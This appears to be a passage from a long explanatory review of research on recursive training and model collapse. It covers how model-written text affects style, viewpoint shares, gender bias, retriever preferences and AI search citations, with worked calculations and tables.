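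In the smallest model, connecting words such as "however" more than doubled in frequency, and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%. Question marks fell by 92% and passive verbs by 56%. Across all five models, a feature's starting frequency predicted its later change only weakly (correlation 0.23). The amount of grammatical structure a feature requires was a better predictor (0.54), and more complex constructions disappeared faster. Further training on human text produced no such pattern.

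Liu assigned the levels of complexity by hand, and some features do not fit the pattern. Exclamation marks, which need no grammar, fell by 99% in the smallest model. Still, the weak effect of frequency is evidence against a simple rich-get-richer account of style. Some features seem to gain because they are easy for models to produce, an advantage that does not depend on how common they are.

### Keeping the old text

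Developers are unlikely to delete all human text after one generation. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the effects of replacing the old text and of keeping it.

Researchers trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, at a sampling temperature of 0.3 or 1. When each new collection replaced the previous one as training data, successive models predicted the original stories less accurately, and the error rose faster at the lower temperature. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones instead, the error stayed the same or fell, even though the original stories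 made up only a fifth of the training set by the fifth generation.

A larger training set does not explain the difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with ever larger collections of new ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly. In this experiment, the original text had to stay in the training set unchanged to prevent the decline. It did not have to be human-written, since the original text, TinyStories, was written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

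A simple calculation shows why keeping everything helps. Suppose each generation estimates some quantity, such as a viewpoint's share of the corpus, by averaging all the data so far. The new batch in generation *t* matches the previous estimate $Y_{t-1}$ except for a random error $U_t$. Because the batch makes up only $1/t$ of the data, the new estimate is

$$Y_t = Y_{t-1} + \frac{U_t}{t}$$

Generation $t$ therefore adds only $1/t^2$ as much squared error as the first generation did, so the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first generation's.

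| Generation | Replace the old data | Replace it with ever larger batches | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

If a viewpoint starts at 70%, with 1,000 pages per generation and all earlier pages kept in the training data, its final share typically differs from 70% by about 1.9 percentage points. As in a large Pólya urn, this stability depends on each model copying its data without favouring either side.

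Rare content can disappear even when old data is kept and overall error stays fairly low. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that generates pictures of faces. When they kept the old photographs, error rose much more slowly than when they replaced them, and the generated pictures still varied in major features such as gender. But the pictures no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

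In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model of language to show that training only on model output always leads to collapse. Mixing in real data can prevent collapse if the amount of synthetic data stays below a limit, which they estimate.

### The dispute over the word "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three are based on the model's error on real data, and require either any increase, a catastrophic increase or an increase without limit. Four others are the loss of rare content, the loss or blending of whole categories, a shrinking spread of outputs, and the appearance of things that real data never contained. The eighth is a slowdown in how much a model improves with more data.

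Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. In a 2023 experiment with generated faces, the distance from real photographs doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used the same graph as evidence that keeping old data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

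Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic set-ups, above all ones that delete the old data. They consider the loss of rare content a real danger, and note that it could particularly harm marginalised groups. Two of them had also worked on the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so their review is not neutral. But they are right to object to set-ups that delete all the old data, since developers have little reason to do this.

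None of the eight definitions is simply that a majority's share grows. A spread that shrinks to zero would eventually imply such growth, but the share can grow long before that while the usual measure of error barely changes. Suppose human text is split 70/30 on some question and a model gives the two answers 77% and 23% of the time, as it would after one round at a temperature of 0.7. Its average prediction loss on that choice rises by only 2%, from 0.611 to 0.624.

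An experiment can therefore find no collapse while the majority's share of the text is growing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found no increase in error when they kept the old stories in the training data, even at a temperature of 0.3, but they did not measure whether some kinds of story became more common. According to the theory of Marchi and colleagues, one output should eventually dominate at that temperature if the models learn their data accurately enough.

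### Fresh human text in every generation

On the real web, people also keep writing. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, therefore included new human texts in their chains of 20 generations. For each generation, they randomly picked one of four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. After the first generation, they fine-tuned each model on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, then added some of its output and some new human texts to the pool.

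With a general collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when models wrote a sixteenth of the added text. The losses were larger at an eighth and a quarter, and leveled off at about half. The pattern differed for other sources. One Reddit collection lost both quality and variety, while another Reddit collection and tweets by US senators lost little. Wikipedia paragraphs deteriorated most at intermediate shares of model-written text. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the models' own biases interact with the human text.

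To find out what makes a source vulnerable, the researchers split four collections into 800 groups of similar texts and ran two chains on each, with models writing an eighth or a quarter of the added text. Groups with more varied wording tended to lose more quality and variety, while higher-quality groups tended to lose less of both. Groups that covered a wider range of meanings also kept more of their quality. These are correlations between groups, so they do not prove that changing any of these properties would change the outcome.

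The damage also stayed largely within each source. Kovač and colleagues trained models on a mixture of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia, then asked for each type of text separately. They tested whether properties of one source predicted losses in that source or in the others. Within sources, 18 of 36 possible effects were statistically significant, compared with three of 72 between sources, which is about as many as chance would produce. If this holds for larger models, repeated training on model-written product reviews could leave a model's writing about government policy mostly unaffected. However, the requests named the type of text, which made it easier for the models to keep the sources separate.

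### What happened to political slant

The senators' tweets allow a more direct test of whether a political majority grows. Kovač and colleagues sorted them into left-wing and right-wing and built five datasets, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the tweets were left-wing. They used Llama 3.3 70B to rate the slant of the tweets that each generation produced.

The results did not fit a tendency to favour the larger side, which would have led to even more right-wing output from the mostly right-wing datasets and more left-wing output from the mostly left-wing ones.

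| Average slant of the human tweets | What happened over the generations |
|---|---|
| Strongly left | Became weaker |
| Moderately left | Became stronger |
| Moderately right | Changed to left |
| Strongly right | Became weaker |

All four results are consistent with a pull towards one position slightly left of centre, which would strengthen a moderate left-wing slant and reverse a moderate right-wing one. In the earlier equation for the odds, this looks more like a constant advantage than an exponent above 1. Every generation started from a fresh pretrained model, so the pull could come from the base models' tendencies.

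Neutral tweets became more common and extreme tweets on both sides less common, while the share of moderately partisan tweets hardly changed. Most of the shift in the averages therefore seems to come from neutral tweets replacing extreme ones. The labels "left" and "right" also depend on where the rating model puts the centre, so the reversal of a moderate slant is less certain than the decline in extreme tweets.

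This experiment addresses viewpoints more directly than the others, and it found no general growth of the political majority. However, it covers only American senators and small models, and measures the tone of tweets rather than which side a model takes on a disputed question.

### Gender gaps over five generations

Social bias could grow even if political slant does not. Kovač and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which repeated fine-tuning amplified bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this for gender and occupation with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters.

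The experiment began with 27,752 human-written biographies, split evenly across 28 professions. After training on these, the model wrote new biographies at a temperature of 0.9. It either continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so that models wrote about 52% of the text, or wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples. The next generation trained on these new biographies, and the process ran for five rounds. In some runs, each round continued training the previous model, while in others each round restarted from the same earlier model.

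Proskurina and colleagues measured bias by giving the model real biographies and asking it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. If the model recognises 90% of female nurses but only 80% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 10 points. They combined the gaps for all professions into one figure, giving large gaps more weight. This figure was 13.2 points after training on the human biographies. The last column below shows the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The score started at 42.1%, and guessing would give 25%.

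| Text used in later rounds | Training | Final gap | Highest gap in later rounds | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | Continued | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Human openings, model continuations | Continued | 19.4 | 20.4 | 32.1% |
| Human openings, model continuations | Restarted | 17.9 | 18.3 | 39.1% |
| Written after human examples | Continued | 13.5 | 18.8 | 24.6% |
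| Written after human examples | Restarted | 18.9 | 19.7 | 37.3% |

The gap rose in all four chains with model-written text and remained clearly higher in three. In the fourth, it fell back almost to where it began, but by then the model scored no better than chance on the knowledge test. The gap did not grow with human text alone, which is fairly good evidence that model-written text caused the increase.

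The result was different for general knowledge. In the control, repeated training on human-written biographies alone cut the MMLU score by 7.5 points, more than in either of the restarted chains. Much of the loss of knowledge therefore probably came from repeated training on a narrow collection, whether people or models wrote it. Proskurina and colleagues also point to falling perplexity as a sign that bias can grow while a model seems to improve. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so it may have fallen only because that text became easier to predict.

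The researchers conclude that the loop strengthens associations already in the data, but their results for individual professions only partly support this. The next table covers six professions that the study classes as mostly female or mostly male, in the chain with human openings and continued training. A positive number means the model recognised members of the larger group more often.

| Profession | Larger group | Its advantage before the loop, in points | After five rounds |
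|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Women | 8.8 | 42.8 |
| Paralegal | Women | 21.2 | 26.9 |
| Dietitian | Women | −0.9 | 4.4 |
| Rapper | Men | 15.3 | 5.3 |
| Surgeon | Men | 4.4 | −0.2 |
| DJ | Men | −0.6 | −1.3 |

Women gained ground in all three mostly female professions and all three mostly male ones. Elsewhere men gained, with the model's advantage for male attorneys, for example, growing from 20.5 to 49 points. The other chains gave mixed results for the same six professions. Overall bias increased, but not consistently in favour of the larger group. Some figures also changed sharply from one round to the next, so the result for any single profession is weak evidence.

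The study also didn't measure what share of the new biographies of nurses were about women. In the chains with human openings, the first 30 tokens often reveal the person's gender, so that share could hardly have changed. A wider gap in recognition is harmful, for example in software that sorts job applications, but it doesn't mean that one group's share of the corpus is growing.

A category's share of the output can also overstate how well the category has survived. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and earlier output, some of it with added noise. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise had altered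 other items enough for the classifier to label them as bags, and had made the typical bags less typical. If something similar happened to text, a minority viewpoint could keep its share of pages while its characteristic arguments disappeared.

### Models that learn from one another

A web crawl contains text from many models, so each developer may also train on competitors' output. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, simulated this with three copies of OPT-350m. They fine-tuned two on different sets of science questions and one on school mathematics. They then trained each copy for 15 generations on a mixture of its original data and text from all three models. Model-written text made up none, half or all of the mixture.

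When half of the training mixture was new, each model improved on subjects outside its own private data. In one comparison, a model's prediction loss on another model's subject fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the loss of the model that specialized in it. The models were not trained on each other's private data, so the information passed between them only through the generated text. Training on model-written text can therefore spread content that only one developer had, rather than lose it.

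The models' performance on each task also became more similar. Vu and colleagues warn that models might come to share viewpoints too, but they measured only performance. Even if viewpoints did converge, the majority view would not necessarily become more common. Suppose 90% of one developer's data favours a position, and another developer's data is split 50/50. Each developer trains a model on half its own data and half the two models' combined output, and both models reproduce the mix of views in their training data exactly. The models settle at 80% and 60% in favour. The gap between them is half what it was in the original data, but the average is still 70%.

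In this example, every model learns from every other, but real developers use some sources and avoid others. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent these choices as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first's output. Stable sources, such as a supply of human data or a model that no longer changes, have no incoming arrows. Wu and colleagues say that a model collapses if its error eventually becomes infinitely larger than it would be with the same amount of human data.

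They prove, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, that the pattern of arrows determines which models collapse. Every model that no stable source can reach, even through other models, collapses. So does every model that learns from one of these, directly or indirectly. The other models do not collapse.

A model trained entirely on synthetic text can therefore avoid collapse if that text comes from a model anchored in human data. Collapse can also occur even when most of a model's training data is human-written, if the rest comes from a group of models that train only on each other.

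Collapse in this sense can be very slow. Suppose a model takes 90% of its data from people and 10% from a second model that retrains only on its own output. The second model's squared error grows by one unit per generation. That error has a weight of one tenth in the first model's average, so the first model's squared error grows by a hundredth of a unit per generation. The first model's squared error has no upper limit, but after ten generations it has grown by only a tenth of a unit.

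The theorem is about error in learning one shared target, and it includes no advantage for models or viewpoints with many links. It also makes the anchoring condition more precise, because a developer who wants stable data must consider both how much human text it uses and how its suppliers trained their models.

### Detecting, weighting and checking synthetic text

Developers can try to limit the loop by removing model-written text before training. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) study the realistic case where human and model-written texts are mixed without labels. Detection helps by raising the human-written share of the corpus. In the earlier 70/30 example, suppose that models wrote 35% of each corpus and that a detector removed four fifths of their pages without deleting any human ones. The model-written share would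 fall to about 10%, and the majority's share would settle near 70.8% instead of 74.1%. A detector that wrongly removed one side's human writing would introduce a new bias.

Another option is to give some texts more weight. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, studied learners that add new data in every round and cannot tell who wrote it. When they estimate an average from all the data with equal weights, the squared error after *t* rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$ if synthetic data make up at most half of each round. Above half, with a synthetic share $\alpha$, it shrinks only in proportion to

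$$t^{-2(1-\alpha)}$$

Halving the error normally takes twice as many rounds. With 75% synthetic data it takes about four times as many, and with 90% it takes about 32 times as many. Giving extra weight to the first round, which contains only real data, reduces the error when the synthetic share is high enough.

Classifiers face a more serious danger than slow progress. Amin and colleagues prove that ordinary retraining can leave them stuck with a wrong rule once more than half of the new data are synthetic. Suppose a model has learned the wrong cut-off between two categories and supplies 60% of the labels in each later round. For the examples it gets wrong, 60% of the new labels repeat its mistake, so a learner that minimizes disagreements with the labels will eventually prefer the wrong cut-off. If the model supplied 40% of the labels, correct labels would outnumber wrong ones and the learner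 would prefer the correct cut-off. Amin and colleagues also construct other learning methods that find the right answer at any level of contamination, but they don't consider how much computation these methods need.

The mistake in this example reinforces itself because the learner adopts whichever label is more common. It corresponds to the earlier case, where early model output kept a view in the minority even though most people held it.

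Verification can break this dependence on numbers. Suppose only 30% of a model's solutions to a set of problems are correct, and a checker accepts every correct solution but only 10% of the wrong ones. Correct solutions then make up 81% of the accepted text. If low-temperature sampling had first reduced their share to 23%, the checker would still raise it to 75%. The checker multiplies the odds of a correct solution by ten, however common correct solutions were beforehand. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) argued that training on ever more synthetic data requires some form of reinforcement like this.

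This works for code that must pass a test and for proofs that software can check. Such checks are the kind of outside standard that preserved structure in Riis's simulation. Developers have no comparable check for disputed political questions and must rely on somebody's preferences. Ferbach and colleagues proved in 2024 that when people select the outputs they like in each round, repeated training optimises the models for those preferences. A viewpoint can then become more common because the selectors like it, even if most of the original writers didn't hold it.

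The outcome also depends on whether the selectors' preferences are independent of the corpus. Imagine a judge that has learned its preferences from the same text as the model it judges. Given one answer from each side, it chooses the majority's with a probability equal to that side's current share. If the developer always draws two answers and keeps the judge's choice, a share *x* becomes

$$x^2 + 2x(1-x)\,x = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

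If the accepted answers replace the corpus in each generation and the judge is retrained on the new corpus, a 70% majority grows to 78%, 88% and then 96% over three generations. If the judge favored neither side, whatever the corpus contained, the majority would stay at 70%.

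## Can the loop run through readers and search engines?

In the training experiments, a model's output went directly into the next model's data. Model output can also feed back in two less direct ways. First, people may adopt what a model tells them and repeat it in their own articles and posts, from which later models learn. This matters because human-written text can anchor a corpus only if people write it independently of the models. Second, a model connected to a search engine may find and cite pages that a model wrote, which requires no retraining.

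### People who consult an AI and each other

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the first route mathematically and includes homophily explicitly. In the model, everyone starts with one noisy but unbiased estimate of some quantity, and no further information arrives. In each round, people average the beliefs of those around them. The best possible result is for everyone to reach the average of all the original estimates.

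The *trust matrix T* describes who listens to whom. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*'s belief, and each person's weights add up to one. The AI has *training weights* $\alpha_j$, which also add up to one and describe how strongly each person's beliefs count in its training data. If $p_i(t)$ is the belief of person *i* in round *t* and $a(t)$ is the AI's output, the two update equations are

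$$a(t+1)=\rho\,a(t)+(1-\rho)\sum_j \alpha_j\,p_j(t)$$

$$p_i(t+1)=(1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t)+\beta_i\,a(t)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is person *i*'s *reliance* on the AI. The number $\rho$ is the fraction of its old output that the AI keeps each round, so a low $\rho$ means fast updating. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, which is a weighted average of the original estimates. The AI changes how much each group's estimates count in that average.

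### A majority and a minority island

Acemoglu and colleagues model homophily by dividing the population into a majority and a minority "island". Two people on the same island are *h* times as likely to be linked as two people on different islands. An *h* of 5 corresponds to about 0.83 on the 0-to-1 scale that Karimi and colleagues use.

Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority and *h* = 5. A majority member gives 10/11 of the weight to other majority members, while a minority member gives majority members 2/7. Even without any AI, homophily gives the majority's original estimates 75.9% of the influence on the final belief, although the majority is only 66.7% of the population.

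Suppose everyone relies on the AI for 10% of their belief and the AI keeps half of its old output in each round. The table shows the majority's final influence, calculated from the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues. Values closer to 66.7% are better.

| Homophily *h* | No AI | 90% of training weight on the majority | 66.7% on the majority | 40% on the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 68.0% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 63.1% |
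| 5 | 75.9% | 79.9% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 79.5% | 87.1% | 70.3% | 51.1% |

When both islands rely on the AI equally, each result is a weighted average of the majority's influence in the network and its weight in the training data. The training data count for 28.5% of that average at *h* = 5. Their share rises to 71.9% at *h* = 50 because so few links cross between the islands that the AI becomes the main connection.

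This is why training that heavily favours the majority does more harm as homophily rises. The network then gives the majority more influence, and the AI's tilt towards the majority also counts for more. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the majority is *r* times as large as the minority, the AI always makes the result worse once the majority's training weight exceeds $r^2/(r^2+1)$, which is 80% in this example.

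Favouring the minority in training helps only at moderate levels of homophily. At *h* = 1.2 the network has little bias to correct, so a training weight of 40% on the majority overcorrects. At *h* = 5 the same weight almost exactly cancels the network's bias. At *h* = 50 the AI dominates the result and pulls the majority's influence far below its fair share.

In every case the majority's influence settles at a fixed level, so an AI trained mostly on the majority enlarges its lead, but the lead stops growing. The training weights are also fixed in this model. If developers gave the majority exactly the influence it already had in the network, the AI would change nothing, much as a language model that copies its data proportionally leaves a 70/30 split unchanged.

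### Why fast updating is risky

Developers do not know exactly how segregated people are or which groups rely on the AI most, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any set of training weights would improve the result in every plausible case.

With the same two islands at *h* = 5 and an AI that updates quickly, keeping only 20% of its old output, the training weights that help depend on which group relies on the AI. If the majority relies almost entirely on the AI and the minority almost ignores it, the AI helps only when the majority has between 62% and 84% of the training weight. If the minority relies on it and the majority ignores it, the range is 20% to 49%, so no training weight works in both cases. The group that ignores the AI holds on to its own beliefs, and the AI passes them to the other group, so the training weights have to limit the influence of the group that ignores it.

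If the AI keeps 90% of its old output instead, the two ranges become 58% to 78% and 44% to 69%. Any weight between 58% and 69% works in both cases. Slow updating helps because the AI's first output came from people's original estimates, before they had influenced each other or seen the AI's output.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists whenever homophily can vary over a wide enough range. Below it, essentially no training weights help in every case. The threshold is never lower than $\rho$ = 0.5 and can be much higher. With a two-to-one majority and homophily anywhere from 5 to 50, the formulas give about 0.98. Helping in every case is a demanding standard, though, and some training weights always help when developers know the network and everyone's reliance on the AI.

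It is hard to say which side of the threshold real language models are on, because a round in the theoretical model has no fixed length. Developers retrain language models far less often than people talk to each other, which suggests slow updating, but people may rely on several AIs at once.

### Local aggregators

Acemoglu and colleagues favour an alternative with several specialised AIs, each trained on information from people who know a subject first-hand. Local newspapers and professional associations could do the same job. This version of their model has two topics, and people on each island have information about only one of them. The true value for both topics is 1, and people who know nothing about a topic start with an estimate of 0.

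In the example with *h* = 5, people's beliefs without any AI end up at 0.76 on the majority's topic and 0.24 on the minority's. Suppose each topic has its own AI, which keeps half of its old output. People on the informed island rely on it for half of their belief, and people elsewhere rely on it for a quarter. The beliefs then rise to 0.93 and 0.74.

With a single AI that uses the same training weights for both topics, the two beliefs always add up to 1, so the two errors do too. With local AIs, the errors add up to less than 1, so the single AI must do worse on at least one topic.

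Part of this advantage comes from the assumptions that uninformed people start with a definite wrong belief rather than no opinion, and that each local AI trains only on the informed island. Someone building such a system would first have to know who is well informed, and people may disagree about that on a disputed political question.

### Signs of lock-in among ChatGPT users

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for this loop in real conversations. They use "lock-in" to mean that some ideas or beliefs become dominant and stay that way. In their theory, an AI learns a user's opinion and repeats it, and the user mistakes the repetition for independent confirmation. The user becomes more confident, the AI learns this increased confidence, and the loop repeats.

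Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 users who, unlike those of Acemoglu and colleagues, keep receiving new evidence. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. The group almost never reaches the truth if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1 to meet the condition. Confidence then grows so fast that new evidence no longer matters, and the group stays near whatever its early, noisy observations suggested. Early luck has a similar effect in a Pólya urn. Qiu and colleagues note that the condition is harder to meet in very large groups than the formula suggests, because people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight.

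They also simulated the process with language models. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and it also played an authority that summarised their views and reported the summary back to them. On all four topics, opinions moved close to one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In one run of 200 rounds, opinions started evenly balanced around 0.5 and ended near 0.9.

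That run is weak evidence that majorities grow, since neither side had a clear majority at the start. Chance or the model's bias could have determined which side won. The simulated people also had instructions to consult the authority and update their views, and they received no outside evidence that might have changed their minds.

The real data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted millions of concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree that places related concepts close together. A set of messages counts as diverse if two concepts picked at random from it usually have little in common. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

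If each new version of a model has learned from users and then narrows their ideas, the diversity of users' messages should start falling faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with available data. For two of the changes, other measures mostly showed the same thing. For the third, an update of GPT-3.5 Turbo, several other measures showed no significant change, and one pointed towards more diversity.

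The longer-term trends were less consistent. Over the whole period, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for time, language and other factors, all six estimates pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

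Several other explanations are possible:

- Users may have moved some kinds of task from one model to another. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the lasting differences in moral and political concepts.
- Something else may have changed around the same dates. Releases by competitors did not coincide with the updates, but with only three updates, coincidences are hard to rule out.
- People who found the models less useful may have stopped using them, which changes the mix of users. This is why the researchers concentrated on heavy users.
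- A new version may encourage different questions simply because it behaves differently. If it refused more requests or gave shorter answers, users' messages could change even if the model had learned nothing from earlier users.

The last explanation matters most for the loop, because it requires only that the model influence its users. Qiu and colleagues are not certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. They measured the variety of concepts people mentioned, which could shrink without changing which opinion is more popular.

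The evidence is better for the first half of this route, in which models influence people. Qiu and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people's opinions shifted after they wrote, searched or talked with a model. But there is no measurement of how much of this shift people carry into text that later models learn from.

### How search tools treat model-written pages

The second route can work much faster. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model searches for pages, adds passages from them to its prompt and bases its answer on those passages. A new page can influence answers as soon as a search engine has indexed it, which may take only days.

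The retriever, the program that picks the passages, can favour some texts over others. Many retrievers are neural networks that turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and compare them. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that such retrievers tended to rank a model's rewrite of a passage above the human original, even though both had the same meaning. They called this "source bias".

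Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that contained a human-written and a model-written version of each passage. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages labelled as relevant or irrelevant to a query favoured the model-written versions on every collection, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. On average, model-written passages took about 55% of the top five places, with higher places counting for more. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results, and some clearly favoured human text.

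The preference therefore seems to come from a retriever's training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested one retriever, Contriever, before and after training on MS MARCO, a standard dataset of search queries and relevant passages. On 7,830 test questions, Contriever at first ranked the correct human passage at the top for 23.5% of questions and the model's rewrite for 19.6%. After the training, the figures were 25.9% and 32.5%.

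Researchers disagree about what the retrievers learn during this training. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that they overrate text that a language model finds easy to predict. Huang and colleagues found that the passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO were more predictable than the rest, as model-written passages are, so a retriever could learn to treat predictable text as relevant. But across 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, predictability was only very weakly related to the retrievers' scores (correlations of −0.02 to −0.03 with perplexity). Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own networks and found that it matched relevance hardly better than chance. Predictability is probably at most a small part of the explanation.

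Like a quality filter's preference for one style, this bias does not depend on a text's viewpoint. Retrievers that Xion and Nejdl trained on model-written passages developed a strong bias toward such text. If developers train new retrievers on text the old ones ranked highly, the bias could grow with each generation, though these studies didn't test that. Commercial search engines also use other signals, such as links, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

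### Which sources AI search cites

Search-connected models cite a few domains often and many others only once or twice. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that the 25 most-cited domains received 30% of ChatGPT's citations, 28% of Gemini's, 32% of Perplexity's and 16% of Copilot's. For each service, between 72% and 88% of the cited domains appeared no more than twice.

Studies often summarise such inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every domain gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single domain gets nearly all of them. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) measured an average of 0.715 for questions about four consumer markets in early 2026, ranging from 0.671 for Perplexity to 0.782 for Google's AI Mode. These values are high, but they do not mean that one source dominates. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), the most-cited domain supplied only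 3.2% of ChatGPT's citations (Wikipedia), 3.1% of DeepSeek's (the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall) and 3.7% of Perplexity's (YouTube). In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), Gemini and Grok had lower Gini values than traditional search engines, though they cited fewer sources overall.

The leading sources also differ between services, and some services seem more likely to cite sources that share their language or owner. Chinese services rarely cited the English-language sites in that study, except for technical ones such as GitHub. Only Wenxin, the assistant made by the Chinese company Baidu, cited articles from Baidu's publishing platform, Baijiahao. Services may therefore favour different sources instead of all strengthening the same ones.

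A widely cited source doesn't necessarily determine the answer, either. *Ask Again* (2026) repeatedly put the same questions to AI search services and compared the ranked lists in their answers, on a scale where 1 means identical. When ChatGPT ran the same search query twice, the similarity was 0.82 if it cited the same domains both times and only slightly lower, 0.77, if it cited different ones.

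These figures are all snapshots, so they show that some sources have a large lead but not whether being cited brings them more citations. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same sources over time and check whether an early citation makes later ones more likely, after allowing for how useful the pages are.

Many of the cited pages already contain model-written text. For its 2026 study *AI Search Collapse*, Graphite ran the pages that ChatGPT cited through an AI-text detector, which classed 38.9% of them as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions were about the best product, business or place, and companies publish a lot of AI text on these subjects. Graphite sells advice on search, so it has a commercial interest in the topic, and its choice of questions reflects what marketers care about.

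### Simulations of repeated retrieval

*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is an academic test of the full loop in which three models from American, Chinese and French companies shared a small imitation of the internet. It began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies (seven positive, seven neutral and six negative). In each round, every model read a random half of the posts and added one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects to the collection. Nobody retrained the models or removed the human posts.

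After 60 rounds, models had written 90% of the collection, and the differences between the three models' answers had shrunk by about three quarters. All three predicted growing mainstream adoption along with "market volatility and security concerns". The starting posts were almost evenly divided, so this agreement did not come from the growth of an initial majority. The experiment used only one question and one-sentence answers, which leave little room for variety.

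Graphite ran a much larger test, also available as an academic paper, *RAG Collapse* (2026). It worked as follows:

1. A model answers a question ten times, using real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it.
2. The model turns one or more of its answers into an online article.
3. The article replaces one or all of the original pages, or joins a pool that a search tool draws from.
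4. The model answers again from the new set of pages, and the process repeats for 10 to 30 rounds.

For questions about the best products or places, Graphite counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same items. For other questions, it counted them as collapsed when another model classified them as paraphrases of each other. By these standards, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse.

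| Set-up | Model | Questions | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page replaced per round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3% | 88% |
| One page replaced per round | Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 3% | 80% |
| One page replaced per round | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 2% | 92% |
| Articles added to a searchable pool | GPT-5.2 | 742 | 7% | 74% |

All the questions in the table asked for the best products, places or similar items. When Graphite added no new articles, the answers did not collapse.

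The models relied heavily on their own articles. In the second round, when one page was the model's own, that page had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. At these rates, a model's own page would get more than a third of the citations even with nine other pages available. Counting pages would therefore greatly underestimate how much the model's earlier answers influence its new ones.

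Graphite suggests that models are biased towards their own work, like the model judges that overrate their own answers. Better quality did not fully explain the difference. Among pages that a model gave top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, its own still had a citation rate of 38.2%, compared with 13.3% for the original pages. But the model's page was also a ready-made answer to the same question, based on the same sources, so any model might find it useful. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model an article that another model had written in the same way, but Graphite did not run that test.

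The results are more reassuring about ordinary AI-written pages. About 40% of the original pages were AI-written, but only about 3% of the questions about products and places had collapsed answers at the start. AI text from many publishers did not by itself make the answers uniform. The answers collapsed when the model's own answers to the same question entered its sources.

### Chance in a list of ten pages

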